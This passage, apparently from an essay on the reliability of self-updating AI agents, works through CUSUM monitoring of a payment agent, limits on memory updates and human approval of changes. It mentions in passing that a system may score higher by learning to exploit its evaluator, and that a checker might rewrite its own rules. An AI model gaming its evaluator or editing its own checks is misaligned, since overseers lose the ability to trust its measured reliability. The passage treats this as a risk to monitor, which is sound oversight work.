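Change detection watches B in live use. One common method, the cumulative sum or CUSUM chart, keeps a running score much like the logarithm of Wald's. To detect a rise from 8 wrong payments per 10,000 to 24, the company would:

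1. Start the score at zero.
2. Add 1.1 (the logarithm of 24/8) for each wrong payment.
3. Subtract 0.0016 (the difference between the two rates) for each payment of any kind, without letting the score fall below zero.
4. Raise an alarm when the score reaches 5.

At the old rate, the score stays near zero and a false alarm comes about once every 290,000 payments, which is about every seven years at 10,000 payments a quarter. At the new rate, the alarm comes after about 4,200 payments on average, by which time B has made about ten wrong payments. A lower threshold would give earlier warnings but more false alarms.

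The calculation assumes that auditors find each wrong payment promptly and that failures are independent. Five payments to the same wrong account would set off the alarm. Pan and colleagues also recommend monitoring the inputs, the tools and contradictions in the memory, which may reveal a change before any failures occur.

Limiting what components can learn can keep the evidence from a snapshot valid for longer. For example, the company could let B store new bank details only after a clerk confirms them, and prevent the checker from rewriting its own rules. If entries added since the last review affect at most 2% of payments, and B fails on 1% of those payments, the new entries account for at most 2 wrong payments per 10,000. Pan and colleagues suggest screening new memory entries, letting old ones expire and blocking entries that contradict each other.

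Ye and colleagues tested a simple form of control. They gave the scoring rules and the errors reported by the websites to the program that wrote the memories, and told it not to store strategies the agent couldn't use. In one shuffled order, this raised the success rate from 49.8% to 52.7%, still below the 54.8% of an agent with no memory.

### Whether a log of repairs is enough

Pan and colleagues believe that established reliability methods can handle systems that improve themselves, as long as engineers log and test each retained update as they would a repair. They would also require a person to approve important changes. A sceptic could reply that a learning system has no stable failure rate for these methods to estimate.

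Some averages of B's failure rate can be measured even though B keeps changing, so the sceptic's objection is too strong if it rules out all measurement. B's average failure rate over the past quarter is a definite quantity, even if the rate changed every day. Its average failure rate over many possible histories of its first year, under a stated update rule, is also definite, although estimating it requires repeated histories and an assumption about how fraudsters would behave. Reliability growth models already allow the failure rate to change over time.

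Work on performative stability shows that a learning system may also stabilize. The company can check this by running the same 10,000 invoices through a snapshot from each month and counting how many decisions change. If 300 decisions change between the first two months, then 90, then 20, the memory is probably stabilizing for that mix of invoices. This check can be done without knowing the right answers, so it can't show that the decisions are correct.

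The stronger objection to Pan and colleagues' approach is that updates can come much faster than failures. If B updates its memory every week, each version handles about 770 payments and makes fewer than one wrong payment on average. Detecting a rise in the failure rate from 0.08% to 0.16% would take about 29,000 payments for each version, or nearly nine months. Even with a complete log of each week's changes, the company couldn't tell which updates did harm.

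Testing each update separately can also miss the effects described above. An update to the first model may pass every test on old invoices and then do worse because the checker or the fraudsters adapt to it. Pan and colleagues acknowledge that a system may score higher because it has learned to exploit its evaluator. They also acknowledge that researchers still lack field records linking agents' failures to versions and exposure.

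Their procedure seems sufficient when updates are rare enough for the company to test each one, and when the other components and the users respond little to the change. B would meet the first condition if the company retrained it once a year, but not if it learned every week. With weekly learning, the company still needs the log to find causes and undo bad updates, but it can claim a failure rate only for a past period or a frozen snapshot. It needs replicated histories to make any claim about the design.
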